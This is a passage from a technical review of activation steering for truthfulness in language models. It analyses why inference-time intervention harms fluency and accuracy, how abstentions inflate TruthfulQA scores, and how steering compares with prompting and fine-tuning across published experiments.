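The later blocks also have less influence on the final result. Because their inputs are rescaled, their outputs stay within a limited range however long the stream vector becomes. A block output of length 30 is 10% as long as a stream vector of length 300, but less than 2% as long as one of length 1,825.

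In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) measured how the length of the residual stream grows in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. Without steering, the length rose smoothly from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last. Deng then added three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, at twelve consecutive layers. By the end of those layers, the stream was up to 3.4 times its normal length. The three vectors pointed in similar directions, so their sum was longer than it would have been if they were at right angles. On a prompt about a public relations crisis, the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%.

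### The output at very large α

At the end of the model, the stream is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the combined output of all the blocks after the steered layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that R(α) stays bounded as α grows without limit, because each block receives a normalised input.

Let N be the final normalisation step. Dividing its input by a positive number doesn't change its output, so

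N(h + αv + R(α)) = N(v + [h + R(α)]/α)

As α grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the result approaches N(v), so the logits approach those the model would compute from the steering vector alone. The prompt can affect the output only through h and R(α), so in the limit it has no effect.

The most probable tokens at α = 200 are consistent with this. For example, steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "neurological".

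On a multiple-choice test, the model would score each listed answer as if the question were missing. Every token would have a fixed probability, so short answers made of words that the vector promotes would tend to score highest. Accuracy could then be near chance even though the model's choices weren't random. ITI adds vectors at several layers, but the same argument applies if v is their sum and isn't zero.

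The limit also bounds the damage, because once the output no longer depends on the prompt, a larger added vector can't remove any more information. In the experiments on eleven models, cross-entropy did level off at large positive and negative α.

### Perplexity and written answers

Pham and Nguyen measured how much ITI reduces fluency on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. It equals the number of equally likely words that would give the same cross-entropy. The table also repeats their scores for written TruthfulQA answers.

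| Model | α | Word perplexity | Written-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 13.7 | 38.4% |
| Llama 2 | 15 | 14.2 | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 | 50 | 133.7 | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 11.95 | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 17.1 | 41.3% |
| Llama 3 | 50 | 4,303 | 41.1% |

The quadratic approximation had failed in both models by α = 50. If cross-entropy had risen with α² from its value at α = 15, perplexity would have reached about 20 in Llama 2 and 620 in Llama 3.

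The recommended strength also harmed Llama 3 much more than Llama 2, raising perplexity by 43% in Llama 3 and 4% in Llama 2. Li and colleagues chose α = 15 for the original LLaMA-7B, and there is no reason to expect the same value to suit later Llama models.

From α = 15 to α = 50, Llama 3's perplexity rose about 250-fold, but its written-answer score fell by only 0.2 points. The score only compares wording, so a garbled answer can earn a point by sharing a few words with a true one. A score of 41.1% is therefore not evidence that the answers were still usable.

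Damage can also increase after the benefit has stopped growing. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering towards fear, sadness or less toxic text grew with steering strength at first, then levelled off. Perplexity and repetition worsened sharply beyond the strength chosen for the main experiments.

### Does the change in length cause the damage?

Pham and Nguyen argue that an editing method has to keep activation lengths close to normal, and that a large α changes them too much. They show that ITI moved the lengths at one layer of Llama 2 much further from normal at α = 200 than at α = 15. Their own method rotates activations without changing their length, and Llama 2's perplexity with this method was 13.7.

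Neither comparison separates the effect of changing the activations' length from that of changing their direction. A larger α also changes their direction more. The rotation method edits only the activations that a probe classifies as untruthful, so its low perplexity could partly come from leaving the activations for much of the text unchanged.

Deng also attributes collapse to growing length, as well as to interference between the vectors. With three vectors, Qwen3.5-4B scored 4% on school mathematics problems under plain addition and 98% under Deng's method, which keeps the length of each attention block's output fixed. But the method also makes the vectors perpendicular to one another and, at the published strengths, turns each output by at most about 9°. The high score could be due to those limits as much as to the fixed length.

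A more direct test of whether the change in length causes the damage is to add the vector and then rescale the activation to its original length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tried this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, positive sentiment and less toxicity. Rescaling made little difference to the target behaviour or to perplexity at any steering strength, which suggests that the change in length is not the main cause of the damage.

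This is good evidence against the claim, although the experiments steered only at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. Length might matter more when a method such as ITI adds vectors earlier, because more blocks then add their outputs to the lengthened stream.

The researchers also varied length and direction separately. They rotated each token's activation until it had a chosen cosine similarity with v, then scaled its length by a fixed factor. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value.

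| Cosine similarity with v | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

For an activation that starts at right angles to v, these rows correspond to turns of about 6°, 17°, 30° and 44°. With the length unchanged, the largest turn multiplied perplexity by 152. Making the activation 20% longer then reduced the damage by almost half, whereas we would expect more damage if added length were harmful.

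With no change in length, the average gain in the target behaviour across the four datasets also rose from 1.6 points at a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 6.7 points at 0.5, then fell to 3.5 points at 0.7.

The paper suggests that a longer activation has more room for other information alongside the steered concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalisation gives the next block the same mixture of the two whatever the activation's length. Length can matter only by changing how large the later blocks' outputs are relative to the residual stream they are added to. If those blocks produce poor outputs from a distorted input, a longer stream would reduce the effect of their errors.

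The perplexities in the table probably overstate the harm from a fixed vector at the same average angle. A fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones, so it hardly turns the first token's activation, which is very long in Llama and Qwen models. The method in the table turns that activation as far as all the others. In another comparison, where both methods kept the activations' original lengths, turning every activation by the same angle raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed vector and rescaling.

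Restoring each activation's original length is not enough to prevent severe damage. Dalili and colleagues' method also does this. With its safeguard for unfamiliar prompts switched off, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's true\*informative score from 43.0% to 67.6%, but accuracy fell from 48.7% to 0.6% on school mathematics problems and from 61.6% to 44.4% on general exam questions.

### Evidence that length can matter

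In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either only the length or only the direction of activations at eight layers of Pythia-410M, moving them the same distance in both cases. When that distance was 20–30% of a typical activation's length, changing the direction raised cross-entropy by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for changing the length.

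On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, changing the length did more harm than changing the direction. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when the length changed, but only to 87.9% when just the direction changed.

The cross-entropy result reversed in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, where small changes in length did about five times as much damage as equally sized changes in direction. We shouldn't dismiss this result, because TinyLlama uses the same type of normalisation as the Llama and Qwen models in most steering experiments.

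Vardhan and Teja's experiment still doesn't show that steering does harm by making activations longer. They lengthened some activations, shortened others and averaged the results, whereas a large added vector only lengthens activations. They also turned activations in random directions instead of towards a learned vector.

### Have the activations left their normal region?

A third explanation is that steering moves activations out of their normal region. Xu and colleagues assume this in their formula for declining usefulness but don't test it directly. An activation could be unusual because of its length, its direction or both, so this explanation is hard to separate from the other two.

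*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers more direct support. The researchers trained a diffusion model on natural activations and used it to move steered activations back towards normal. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the steered concept. The correction therefore did more than weaken the steering. But it could change both the length and the direction of the activations, so we can't tell which change helped.

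The paper also reports that its steering vectors often had to be at least as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, adding a vector of equal length turns the activation by 45°, so even a useful steering vector can take the activation far from its original direction.

An activation can also become less useful while staying within the normal region. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* kept each activation's length and cosine similarity with v fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11°. This raised perplexity by 22–23% on average. Turning in random directions raised it by 15–21%, while turning in directions along which activations naturally vary a lot raised it by 32–43%.

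The loss was larger along the high-variance directions than along the random ones, which suggests that steering also does damage by overwriting information about the current text. If unfamiliar activations were the main problem, we might expect random directions to do more harm, because natural activations vary less along them. This is weak evidence, because the test used only two directions of each kind.

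## Why one direction and one strength do not suit every question

At its recommended strength, ITI barely affected Llama 2's fluency but still spoiled nine correct answers. Adding one vector at one strength for every question rests on four assumptions, each true in some cases and false in many others: that the direction controls whether an answer is true and doesn't merely predict it, that the same direction works for every question, that one strength suits them all, and that the model has the right answer stored somewhere.

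### Does the direction control the answer or only predict it?

A model's activations along a direction can differ between true and false answers without influencing what the model writes. In that case, adding a vector in that direction would not change the model's answers.

*Detection Without Correction* gives the clearest evidence of this, with a fix rate of zero. Seven models each answered 500 questions from the TriviaQA trivia dataset, and together they gave roughly 2,500 wrong answers. For each model, the researchers computed the difference of means at the layer where a probe best predicted wrong answers, then added it at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They tried strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in both directions.

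Steering at one position in one layer is a much narrower edit than ITI, though moving the edit to the last layer didn't help. The probe directions were also weak predictors of error. Depending on the model, a probe rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 58–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A result of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. Even a useless vector should correct a few answers by luck. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a random vector corrected 6–9% of the errors on questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt. *Detection Without Correction* reports zero corrections even when the models sampled their answers at random, which sometimes corrects a wrong answer without any steering. Perhaps the edit hardly changed the output, or perhaps something went wrong in the experiment. Either way, the zero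 is weaker evidence about truth directions in general than it seems.

ITI has done better on the same kind of question. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applied ITI vectors built from TruthfulQA to multiple-choice versions of two other datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The MC2 score rose from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA and from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. These directions therefore have some influence on answers outside the benchmark that produced them. But MC2 can rise without any answer changing from wrong to right, whereas *Detection Without Correction* required the model to write the right answer.

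In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example of prediction without control. They asked a small Gemma 2 model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them perfectly. But when the researchers added this vector to make the model refuse questions about invented things, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

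The paper also derives two directions from the model's output weights, one for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and one for words of refusal. The cautious direction detected invented things almost perfectly, but it was about 83° from the refusal direction, and two unrelated directions would be about 89° apart. This wide angle is a poor guide to what steering will do, though the paper treats it as a sign of the gap between detection and control. Adding the cautious direction still reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, and a small Llama model with a similar angle refused every question about invented things without any steering.

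Turning the cautious direction 15° towards refusal worked better. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on 30 with subtler inventions. Only one of 55 answers about real things became a false refusal. The samples are small, and a refusal prevents a false answer without supplying a true one.

### Different questions have different truth directions

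A direction common to many domains may work less well as a fixed vector than one specific to a single domain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated a general truth direction from domain-specific ones and added each to the same layer. The domain-specific directions raised the paper's measure of truthful behaviour by 0.05 on average, while the general one lowered it by 0.07. There were exceptions, such as the direction specific to sycophancy, which did even more harm than the general one. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

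Truth directions also change with the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on prompts with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct. For factual recall questions, the two sets of probe directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers.

Perpendicular probes are weaker evidence against a single steering vector than they seem, because they might be detecting the same information. Many different directions can classify the same data equally well. Galeone and colleagues, for example, found two detectors that were nearly perpendicular, yet both were nearly perfect. A stronger test would be to build a vector under one instruction, add it under another and count the answers that change.

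### Correct answers receive the push too

Even within one kind of question, the activations for true and false answers overlap. ITI's best probe misclassifies about one answer in six. Adding a fixed vector can't reduce this overlap, because it moves both groups by the same amount.

ITI also moves answers a long way. It measures its push in standard deviations of all the recorded outputs, true and false together. If a head had about equal numbers of true and false answers, with all the true ones at one point along the direction and all the false ones at another, the standard deviation would be half the distance between the points. Any spread within the groups makes the standard deviation larger relative to that distance, so the two means are at most about two standard deviations apart. At α = 15, ITI therefore pushes every answer at least seven times the distance between the average false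 answer and the average true one. An answer that was already on the true side ends up far outside the range where true answers normally lie.

One possible improvement is to push correct answers less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*. They stopped a model partway through a solution and let it continue ten times. They labelled the reasoning correct if all ten attempts reached the right answer and faulty if none did, and discarded the rest. They then set the strength of the push according to where the activation lay along the difference between the two groups' means. The groups overlapped so much that correct reasoning still received 0.394 times the push that faulty reasoning did.

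Wang and colleagues conclude that mean-difference steering is "a losing proposition" because it harms correct reasoning more than it helps faulty reasoning. The ratio of 0.394 doesn't establish that, because it compares the sizes of two pushes, and a push doesn't always change the answer. The ratio is 1 for an ordinary fixed vector such as ITI's, which can still correct more answers than it spoils. In their tests, ITI raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model from 69.2% to 71.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It lowered the score on a harder set from 40.0% to 37.5%, but that set is so small that the drop is only one answer.

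### Measuring along a better direction

Their remedy is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the variation within each. The direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations for correct and faulty reasoning, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together within a group. If the numbers vary independently, this simply divides each difference by its variance, as in the earlier two-number example of a probe.

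The strength of the push then depends on the activation's position p along w:

η = α · tanh(max(0, (m − p)/s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the positions for correct reasoning. An activation at or above m gets no push. An activation one standard deviation below m gets a push of 76% of α, and the push approaches α, but never exceeds it, as the activation falls further below m.

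The formula reduces the unwanted pushes but doesn't remove them, because about half of all correct activations lie below their own mean and still get some push. If their positions follow a normal distribution, correct activations receive 28% of the maximum push on average, however well w separates the groups.

On MATH500, the small Qwen model scored 74.8% with the discriminant direction, w, and 72.6% when Wang and colleagues replaced it with the mean difference. This may be compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that discriminant directions are poor for steering towards truth, because Wang and colleagues use w both to decide how hard to push and to choose which way to push. The gain may come entirely from using w to decide how hard to push, which is a detection task. A method that measured along w and pushed along the mean difference would test this, and might do better than using either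 direction for both.

They also sorted the reasoning into clusters and computed a direction for each, since different questions need different directions. The score was 72.8% with one cluster, 74.8% with five and 72.4% with eight. With eight, each cluster probably had too few examples for a reliable estimate. The best and worst scores differ by only 12 problems out of 500, and the researchers chose five clusters partly because that scored best, so this is slight evidence that several directions are better than one.

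### Questions that move the wrong way

For some questions, the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on a wide range of behaviours and found that in many of the less reliable datasets, almost half of the inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. This was partly because of a preference for particular answer tokens. A vector might work when the desired answer was "A" and have the opposite effect when it was "B", even though the training examples had equal numbers of each.

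*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested two chat models, one from the Llama 2 family and one from Qwen. The behaviours that were difficult to steer in one were mostly difficult in the other too, so the difficulty seems to come largely from the data. Vectors also carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to behave in the desired way. This is a problem for truthfulness, where we most want steering to work on questions the model gets wrong.

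*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the training prompts. Each produced vectors that worked on average but moved 29–43% of the test examples in the wrong direction. The vectors were more reliable when the differences between the paired training examples pointed in similar directions.

Suppose the difference between the true and false activations is (1, 3) for half the questions and (1, −3) for the rest. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is 72° away from both. The second component, which separates true from false most strongly, cancels out, so the steering vector contains only the smaller component that the two kinds of question share.

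Steering can reduce an answer's lead over the alternatives without changing the answer, so the share of examples that move the wrong way is not the share of correct answers that steering spoils. Most of the behaviours in these studies are also unrelated to factual accuracy.

### The same method in different models

Results can vary just as much between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of them, DoLa, aims to improve factual accuracy without adding a vector. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers.

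Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, and only the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and a Pythia model improved. Llama's MC1 score rose from 26% to 32%. Five models stayed the same and three got worse, including the largest Qwen 2 model, which fell from 44% to 39%. These were the best results from a search over DoLa's settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason. In several models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same point in the layers, so DoLa, which works by comparing layers, has little basis for telling them apart.

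The other two methods take vectors that represent a task, such as translating a word, and either replace activations with them or add them to activations. Their results also varied widely between models. None of these results test ITI directly, but ITI's effect varied too. It raised Llama 2's MC1 score and lowered Qwen2.5's almost to chance.

### Choosing a strength for each question

In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ITI on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using questions from Natural Questions and strengths (α) of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The model answered some questions correctly only at low strengths and others only at high ones. It answered one question, about which flag is red with a gold star, incorrectly at all five strengths.

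The LITO method is designed to pick the right strength for each question. It generates an answer at each of the five strengths and averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of each answer. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, reads the five averages in order, so it can take into account how the answer changes as the strength increases. The network estimates the probability that each answer is correct. Among the answers rated above 50%, LITO returns the one in which the language model itself was most confident. If no answer is rated above 50%, it returns "I have no comment".

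Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measure success with what they call the TA score:

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Truthfulness is the share of answers that are either correct or abstentions. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 scored as follows:

| Method | TA score | Can the method itself abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.2 | No |
| ITI at the best single strength | 31.7 | No |
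| Most common of the five answers | 31.7 | No |
| Most confident of the five answers | 31.3 | No |
| Most confident, if confidence is above 0.6 | 33.5 | Yes |
| LITO | 38.8 | Yes |

(The prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, so some abstentions may occur in every row.)

Abstention alone could produce LITO's gain of 7.1 points over the best single strength, so the gain is not by itself good evidence for adapting α to the question. If a model gets 31.7% of the questions right and never abstains, its accuracy, truthfulness and TA score are all 31.7%. If it then replaces 23% of its wrong answers with "I have no comment", its truthfulness rises to 47.5% and its TA score to 38.8%, while its accuracy stays the same.

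In the table, the two methods that choose among the five answers without a rule for abstaining did no better than the best single strength, and adding such a rule to one of them gained 2.2 points. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also write that LITO loses some accuracy while gaining truthfulness. So most of LITO's gain probably comes from choosing when to abstain, which is useful, rather than from choosing an α that turns wrong answers into right ones.

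Across four datasets and five models, LITO beat the best single strength in 18 of 20 cases. It helped GPT-2 models most, which get most questions wrong and so benefit most from abstaining. On TruthfulQA, the Llama 2 model scored 49.6 with LITO and 49.9 with the best single strength. The comparison is a little unfair to LITO, because the researchers picked the best single strength after seeing the results. LITO has to generate every answer five times.

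The right strength could vary within a single answer too. Wang and colleagues restarted a model at different points in its wrong solutions and recorded how often at least one new attempt succeeded. The rate was 62.9% for restarts in the first fifth of the solution and 24.9% for those in the last, presumably because the later steps already depended on the mistake. Their method therefore steers only early sentences about which the model is uncertain. But removing the limit to early sentences lowered the MATH500 score only from 74.8% to 74.0%, and steering confident sentences as well raised it slightly, to 75.2%. The restrictions saved computation but had little effect on accuracy, so steering the additional sentences seems to have been mostly harmless.

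### When the model doesn't know the answer

Adding a fixed vector won't give a model a fact it never learned, such as which country's flag is red with a gold star. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by separating the errors models make despite knowing the answer from those they make because they don't know it.

In one experiment, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every TriviaQA question six times. A fact counted as known if all six answers were right, and as unknown if all six were wrong. The models then answered the known questions again with a different prompt. Some prompts contained typing errors or adopted a persona, and others simply asked for accurate answers. All of them led the models to answer some of the known questions incorrectly. For example, a Llama model that had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal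 switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

Simhi and colleagues steered 48 attention heads with mean-difference vectors, much as ITI does, and computed separate vectors for the two kinds of error. Steering corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on unknown facts, depending on the model and prompt.

Steering clearly works better when the model knows the right answer, but it still failed to correct about four in five of the errors in those cases. Even that result may overstate how well steering works, because a small change of prompt had caused these errors. The model probably gave the right answer only slightly less probability than the wrong one, and the vector may have done little more than undo the effect of the prompt. Long-standing misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA could be harder to correct.

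Steering corrected some of the unknown facts, partly because six attempts can miss knowledge that the model seldom expresses. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Other corrections may be lucky guesses. Sadeghi and Becker's vector for "unknown" corrected 3–11% of the errors where the model had found the right answer in another attempt, about as many as their random vector did, so a small change in any direction was probably enough to correct those answers.

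Llama 3.1 8B always answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly (the known questions) and never answered 30.6% correctly (the unknown ones). Prompts asking for the truth led it to answer 5.3% of the known questions wrongly, which is 3.5% of all questions. So about nine in ten of its errors concerned facts it showed no sign of knowing. At the measured rates, steering would correct roughly 0.6% of all questions from the known group and 1.4% from the unknown group, raising overall accuracy by about 2 points. Spoiling just over 3% of the model's right answers would cancel that gain, and on TruthfulQA, ITI spoiled 7.4% of Llama 2's right answers.

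## Costs that the truthfulness score does not show

A steering vector can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can stop the model from answering. That is often enough to score well on TruthfulQA, where Lin and colleagues count both "No comment" and true but irrelevant statements as truthful. A vector can therefore raise the score by making answers less informative. It can also damage the model's arithmetic without changing the score.

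### How much of the gain comes from saying less

ITI's most impressive result in *Inference-Time Intervention* is for Vicuna, whose share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, not far below the 94% that a human scored. But its true\*informative score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. If this score is the share of answers that were both true and informative, the share that were true but uninformative rose from 4.1% to 14.6%. Uninformative answers would then account for nearly a third of the 33-point gain in true answers.

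The score may instead be the product of the two overall percentages. LLaMA-7B's unsteered answers were 31.6% true and 96.7% informative, which gives 30.6%, close to the reported 30.5%. On this interpretation, Vicuna's informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. If all the uninformative answers were true, they would account for 28% of the gain. Their share of the gain is therefore roughly three tenths under either interpretation, and most of Vicuna's improvement remains without them.

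Steering for truth doesn't have to make a model evasive. Alpaca's share of true answers rose by 33.9 points and its true\*informative score by 32.6, so uninformative answers explain little more than one point of the gain.

At high strengths, adding the vector tends to make the model decline to answer more often. Li and colleagues counted how often LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" as they increased the vector's strength, α, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. They advise users who worry most about false answers to raise α, and users who also want helpful answers to be more careful. One likely reason for the trade-off is that "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions. The average activation for true answers therefore includes abstentions, and the vector points partly towards abstaining.

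On the TA score of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, which gives less credit for declining to answer, ITI lowered Vicuna's TruthfulQA result from 43.1 to 41.5 even at the best of five strengths. The comparison with the 2023 result is imperfect, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added probe weights instead of mean differences and used a prompt that already encouraged abstention. Still, across four datasets and three Llama-family models, ITI's median gain was only about 0.65 points, even with the strength chosen after seeing the results.

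### What the corrected answers look like

Li and colleagues published LLaMA-7B's answers with and without steering. Across the 84 questions in the first five categories, 23 answers changed from false to true and 6 changed from true to false. Some of the 23 are real corrections. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, the unsteered model answered that global warming wasn't happening, and the steered model answered that cold weather tells us nothing about it.

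Thirteen of the 23 are in three categories of trick questions, which describe someone or something obscure in words that suggest a more famous namesake. All thirteen count as helpful flips, although none of the new answers is right. For a question about Bill Haslam, the model switched from "Bill Gates" to "I have no comment". For Jennifer Love Hewitt, it switched from "Jennifer Lopez" to "Jennifer". For Donald Sutherland, it replaced "Donald Trump" with a true sentence about Trump's career.

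Steering can also make a model answer a question it would otherwise decline. When asked which company makes the objectively best razor, the model gave no comment without steering but recommended Gillette with it.

The automatic grader accepted a steered answer that falsely claimed Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, and it rejected an answer that correctly gave Avril Lavigne's birthplace and year of birth. When Li and colleagues graded LLaMA-7B's answers themselves, without knowing which were steered, they found that the automatic graders slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. They saw no sign that the graders favoured either the steered or the unsteered answers.

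### Effects on other tasks

The early evidence on other tasks was favourable. Li and colleagues applied the vectors and settings they had found with TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other datasets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, rather than write a correct answer itself. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so steering moved the model from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better on Natural Questions.

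Later results are much worse. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards truthfulness with three methods, as baselines for a method that edits the model's weights. When they increased the strength of any of the three, accuracy on commonsense questions, programming questions and school arithmetic fell rapidly as truthfulness rose.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) helps explain the difference because it compares ITI with Turner and colleagues' activation addition on the same models. The researchers tuned each method for its main scores and the diversity of its text. They used MMLU only after tuning, to check for side effects.

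| Model | Method | True | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 50.6% | 96.1% | 51.9% |
| | ITI | 50.2% | 94.7% | 54.0% |
| | Activation addition | 67.9% | 86.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.4% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| | ITI | 59.1% | 90.1% | 67.2% |
| | Activation addition | 65.3% | 90.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 55.2% | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| | ITI | 59.1% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
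| | Activation addition | 62.0% | 90.3% | 61.0% |

Activation addition lowered each model's MMLU score by 17 or 18 points. Random guessing would score 25%, so Llama-3-8B lost almost half of its advantage over guessing and Gemma lost more than 60%. ITI did not measurably lower any of the models' scores. The age of the models therefore can't be the main reason for the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results.

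Part of the reason is that ITI had a smaller effect on truthfulness. It had none on Gemma, so we shouldn't expect side effects there. On Llama-3-8B, however, ITI increased true answers by about two thirds as much as activation addition did, and the MMLU score rose by 2.5 points, about as much as it varied between runs.

Where the vector is added probably matters too. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared adding persona vectors to the residual stream with adding them to just three attention heads. They measured how strongly the models could express or suppress a trait while still writing coherent text. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. They suggest that a vector added to the stream also amplifies unrelated information, because the stream contains the output of every earlier block.

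But steering heads can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy on other tasks. When Sun and colleagues used ITI to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refuse harmful requests, steering 96 heads at α = 5 lowered its average accuracy on the three other tasks from 35.5% to 27.2%, and steering 192 heads lowered it to 9.0%. These vectors were for refusal, and both settings used more heads than the 48 that Li and colleagues chose for truthfulness.

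The tasks also differ in answer length. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, but an arithmetic problem takes several written steps, with the vector added at every token, so an early mistake can spoil the steps after it. Answer length can't explain the losses on commonsense questions, which are multiple-choice. Starting accuracy may matter more there. LLaMA-7B was only 11 points above guessing on MMLU, so it had few correct answers to lose, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the commonsense questions correctly without steering.

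Steering can still reduce accuracy on other tasks when it is adjusted to each activation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* introduces a method that makes this adjustment. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's share of true answers from 57.0% to 86.8% with no loss of informativeness, but MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

### Text that falls apart while exam scores hold

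Steering can also make a model's answers less coherent and less relevant to the question. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and asked GPT-4.1 to rate the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 when they described the behaviour in the prompt instead. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted.

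These averages probably overstate how much steering lowers the ratings at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and both ratings fell steadily towards zero as the coefficient increased, so the averages appear to include settings that nobody would choose. But the loss of relevance is a particular concern for truthfulness, because a steered model that produces true but irrelevant statements would score lower on relevance and higher on truthfulness.

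Their results also depended on whether the behaviour required knowledge. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Truthfulness vectors likewise work better on errors about facts the model has learned.

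Izawa and colleagues looked at how coherence changes in each direction. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Coherence fell in both directions, but it fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attribute this to the model being pushed towards text unlike anything it normally writes. (For hallucination, the result is partly built in, because their coherence score also penalises made-up facts.)

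If that explanation is right, reversing a truthfulness vector to make a chat model lie should degrade its text sooner than steering it towards truthfulness, because the model's training already favours truthful answers. Izawa and colleagues didn't test a truthfulness vector, so this is a guess.

Standard benchmarks largely failed to detect the loss of coherence. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU stayed within 0.5% of its original level, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. This is probably again because exam answers are very short. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly, and later than coherence did, and perplexity was also unreliable. A drop in MMLU like the one under activation addition is good evidence of damage, but a stable score is weak evidence that a steered model can still write a sensible paragraph.

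### Does steering beat a longer prompt?

These drawbacks are harder to accept because a simpler method, putting examples in the prompt, had already beaten ITI on LLaMA-7B in 2023. Li and colleagues got almost the same share of true answers with both methods, 49.1% with ITI and 49.5% with the examples, but their reported scores imply that about 89% of the answers were informative with ITI and practically all of them with the examples. The examples also raised MC1 accuracy to 32.5%, while ITI alone barely changed it, and adding ITI to the examples left it at 32.5%.

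ITI beat fine-tuning the whole model on those questions. Fine-tuning gave 47.1% true answers but a true\*informative score of only 36.1%. Sun and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a small set of truthful answers brought modest gains but a noticeable loss on other tasks. Prompting is therefore the strongest simple alternative to ITI.

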